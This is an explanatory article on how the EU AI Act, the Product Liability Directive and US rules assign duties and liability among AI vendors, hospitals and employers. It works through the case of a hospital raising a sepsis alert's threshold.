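The EU's 2024 AI Act calls the vendor the provider and the organisation that uses the system the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge (definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). A deployer uses a system under its own authority (VDE, *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). A hospital that builds a model for its own wards is both provider and deployer.

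The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit or helping the police. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* puts most AI medical devices in this second group, including software that supports clinical decisions, so a sepsis alert would probably count as high-risk.

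The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works and make it suitably accurate. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements for a stated purpose. These duties cover the label, the features and the training data, which a hospital usually can't change.

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists the deployer's duties, which concern how the system is used. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, make sure any input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the regulator and stop using the system.

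The deployer must also monitor the system, but only "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions require a hospital to measure the alert's sensitivity on its own patients every year, the hospital must do so. Without any instruction on local testing, it may be able to accept the default cut-off and never check it. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks, so the hospital would at least have the vendor's figures.

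### The right to override

The Act's rule on human oversight is meant to ensure that frontline staff can disagree with a model. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

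These duties would cover some of the problems that staff have had with earlier models. Suppose an insurer's care coordinators could override a predicted length of stay but lost their jobs if they did it often, as STAT's sources alleged at naviHealth. A regulator could argue that these coordinators lacked the authority the Act requires. The Act doesn't mention time, although "support" could include it. A nurse with twelve patients may have everything else the Act requires but no time to check the model's output.

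Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act names the bias only in the provider's duties, yet the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and what happens to those who disagree with the software. In July 2026 the EU also weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

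A right to override also doesn't help a patient who never triggers an alert. The provider must enable overseers to notice when the system isn't working properly, but a model that misses 40% of sepsis cases at its chosen cut-off may be working as its designers intended.

A stricter rule for some biometric systems, such as those that match faces, requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police and border officers from this rule as disproportionate, even though their mistakes are the most likely to get an innocent person arrested.

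### When a customer becomes the provider

Duties can move from the vendor to the customer. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original vendor is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. Since July 2026 the Act has provided for fines for vendors that don't.

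It is unclear whether a hospital that changes a threshold has made a substantial modification. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a change is substantial if the original conformity assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer's HR department uses a settings screen supplied by the vendor to lower the cut-off for shortlisting applicants and change the scoring weights. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has changed the code or the training data. Schnurr doesn't decide whether this is a substantial modification and asks the EU's AI Office to settle the question in guidelines, which the office was still drafting in June.

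Treating a changed cut-off as a substantial modification would discourage the local tuning that Epic recommends, because a hospital that adjusted its sepsis alert to suit its own patients would take on a vendor's legal duties, while one that kept a badly chosen default would not. But if changing a cut-off never counted as a substantial modification, a hospital could make an alert nearly useless without anyone having to reassess it.

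A vendor can often keep a changed setting from counting as a modification by covering it in the first conformity assessment. If that assessment covers every cut-off from 5 to 8, the vendor has foreseen a hospital's move from 6 to 7. If it covers only 6, the same move looks more like a modification. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice, because the breadth of the first assessment determines who bears the cost of later ones. The vendor's design choices could therefore determine both what a setting does and how much legal risk a hospital takes by changing it.

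Retraining a model on a hospital's own patients' data, as Epic advises, raises the same problem. Under the Act, the retraining would probably count as routine if the vendor had planned and assessed it, but a hospital that retrained the model on its own initiative might become a provider.

A threshold can change without anyone at the hospital deciding to change it. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one vendor's software rates patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's alarm uses that rating to set each patient's alert threshold on the ward. The first vendor releases a routine update that makes its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm now receives a different range of ratings from the one its own vendor tested, so it may work less well even though nobody modified it. Under the Act, each system is assessed separately, so it isn't clear who should have checked that the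 two work together.

### The new dates

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

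The same regulation lets the Commission limit some duties, including human oversight and the rule on substantial modification, for regulated products where existing safety law protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to say which duties it will limit, so some of the rules for a hospital's sepsis alert could change before they apply.

A vendor that sells even one copy of a model before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include models made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

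Exempting old designs from new rules gives vendors a reason to leave old models alone, though there is a fair argument for it, since a vendor can't document choices that nobody recorded at the time. Many hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after a better one came out. Under the EU's rule, a vendor could face a full conformity assessment if it improved such a model, but would not if it kept selling the old version.

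### Who pays for an injury

The AI Act relies on regulators and fines, and doesn't compensate anyone. An injured patient would instead seek compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

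That standard is hard to apply to a threshold, because one missed patient doesn't make an alert defective. The patient's family would do better to argue that the model missed far more cases than the vendor had stated, or that the vendor recommended a cut-off without warning hospitals how many cases it would miss.

Two changes make such a case easier to bring. Courts must be able to order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) by the law firm Reed Smith. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Reed Smith adds that letters and memos from a company's in-house lawyers aren't privileged in many EU countries. Workday used legal privilege to withhold its bias tests from applicants in California, but a vendor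 that ran its tests through in-house lawyers might find that harder in an EU injury case.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so applicants refused a job or a loan because of a biased score would have to rely on other laws.

The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the directive's starting date in May. The published text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the corrected text says after 8 December, so products first sold on the 9th are included. Older products stay under the previous rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new ones.

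A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect, and a patient generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states that had finished, twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five that had made no known progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government still hadn't put a bill before parliament.

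### American rules for hospitals and employers

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the AI Act. In health care, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal health funding. One section of a 2024 rule under that law (45 CFR 92.210) required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use inputs that measure race, sex, age, disability and similar traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It doesn't bind a vendor that only sells the software. A hospital that checked the inputs to Optum's care-management model for race would have missed the model's racial bias, which came from the label it was trained to predict.

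A hospital can search a model's inputs only if somebody tells it what they are. Another federal rule from the same period, HTI-1, therefore required vendors of certified record systems to show users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, training data and test results. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping this requirement to reduce the burden on vendors. Hospitals would still have to check for discrimination, but they would lose one of the few rules that help them do it.

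The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors and nurses. One condition is that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption therefore depends partly on whether users can check the software's advice, and a sepsis score built from dozens of weighted inputs seems a poor fit for that condition.

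Hiring rules have also placed duties first on the customer. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

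California's employment regulations of October 2025 can cover vendors as well as employers, because they define an employer's agent broadly enough to include a company that screens applicants on the employer's behalf. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* are trying to prove this kind of relationship. The regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. As originally written, Colorado's 2024 AI law required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, but the legislature postponed it in 2025.

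### What contracts can move

Vendors and customers can shift some of these burdens between themselves, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to cover the other's losses. A vendor might promise to pay if its model injures someone, provided the hospital kept the recommended threshold. Or the vendor might disclaim all responsibility for clinical decisions and ask the hospital to indemnify it.

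Under the EU directive, no such clause affects the injured patient, because a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. If two companies are liable for the same injury, either can have to pay the whole amount, and their contract may decide whether it can recover a share from the other. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes that the directive lets a small company that makes a software component agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer won't seek a share from it. This protects a start-up from ruin, but the company that wrote the faulty part may then pay nothing.

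Contracts also affect what information a company can get from its suppliers. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the documents, technical access and help it needs. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, and the Act protects trade secrets. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts let them obtain the information they would need to defend a claim. A hospital would be wise to do the same before it buys a model, because a vendor has much less reason to share test results after a patient has died.

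### A hospital raises its threshold

Suppose a German hospital buys a vendor's new sepsis model in 2027. The vendor recommends a threshold of 6, but the settings screen accepts any number. At 6, the model catches 60 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Nurses complain about false alarms, so a hospital committee raises the threshold to 9, where the model catches 45. A man whose score peaks at 7 gets no alert and dies of sepsis.

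If he dies before August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties won't yet apply. The German law putting the directive into effect should cover the product, so his family could sue the vendor without proving that it was careless. The vendor would answer that its model would have flagged him at a threshold of 6, and that any defect appeared when the hospital raised it to 9. That is a recognised defence, but it fails if the defect came from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The family could argue that the vendor built the settings screen, could foresee that hospitals would use it, and didn't warn them how many more cases they would miss at 9. It's unsettled whether a court would treat a setting the customer chose as within the vendor's control.

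The family could also sue the hospital. Normally the family would have to show that the hospital was negligent, for example, that the committee never looked up the sensitivity at 9. But a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer and is liable even if it was not at fault. DataGuidance notes that the directive treats changes made through software like any other modification. So whether the family has to prove negligence could depend on whether moving a threshold is a substantial modification, which is the same unanswered question as under the AI Act.

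Under the EU's general guide to product rules, as summarised by Schnurr, a change made after sale is substantial, roughly, if the first risk assessment didn't cover it, it creates a new danger or increases an existing one, and the product then needs extra safeguards. The higher threshold raised the risk for the 15 in every 100 sepsis patients whom the model no longer catches. But it spared other patients needless antibiotics, and nurses may respond faster to the remaining alerts. To decide whether the overall risk went up, a court would have to weigh missed cases against false alarms, which is the value judgement the committee made when it chose a threshold of 9.

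The family must also show that an alert would probably have saved him. The hospital's records may show that his score reached 7, but that doesn't establish whether a nurse would have responded in time or whether treatment would have worked.

If the hospital bought a newly designed model after August 2028, the AI Act would require the vendor to provide clear instructions and a system that staff could oversee. The hospital would have to follow those instructions, monitor the results and assign competent people to oversee the system. Changing the alert to 9 against the vendor's advice could therefore be a breach. If regulators treated the change as a substantial modification, the hospital would need a new conformity assessment before using the alert at 9.

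In the United States, the family would probably begin with a malpractice claim against the hospital. The Section 1557 rule would matter only if the threshold had a discriminatory effect, for example by missing far more women than men. HTI-1 might help show what the vendor had told the hospital. The family might also be able to sue the vendor for a defective product, but that would depend heavily on state law, and American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product.

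None of the AI rules in this example gives the nurse on shift any duties of her own, but she could still be liable under ordinary professional standards if she ignored a patient who was obviously very ill.

### Choosing, checking and paying

Legislators can assign a duty to the party that made the choice, the party best able to check it, or the party best able to pay when it goes wrong.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What the duty mainly follows | Starting date |
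|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider duties | Vendor | Power to choose | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, deployer duties | Hospital or employer | Power to check | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, substantial modification | Whoever makes the change | Power to choose | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Ability to pay | 9 December 2026 |
| Section 1557 rule on decision tools | Hospital | Power to check | May 2025 |
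| HTI-1 | Record-system vendor | Power to choose | January 2025 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer | Power to check | July 2023 |

When many people contributed to a harm, making the manufacturer pay means the victim doesn't have to work out whose fault it was. A large vendor can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers, but the argument is weaker for small firms. Januschewsky, who is about to release his first app for other people, thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act to small software businesses.

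Rules that assign duties to whoever can check an AI model often place those duties on customers who can't. Many independent American hospitals don't test their predictive models, and small employers have too few applicants to measure a hiring tool's bias. A duty to check does little for patients or applicants if the hospital or employer can't get the data or staff to do it.

In *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. For a threshold, that is rarely one organisation, since the vendor knows how the model errs and the hospital knows its patients and staffing. The AI Act requires vendors to share failure modes and give access for testing, but only to a customer that has become the provider. A hospital that is still deciding whether to move its threshold has only the vendor's instructions, unless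 it negotiated for more in its contract.
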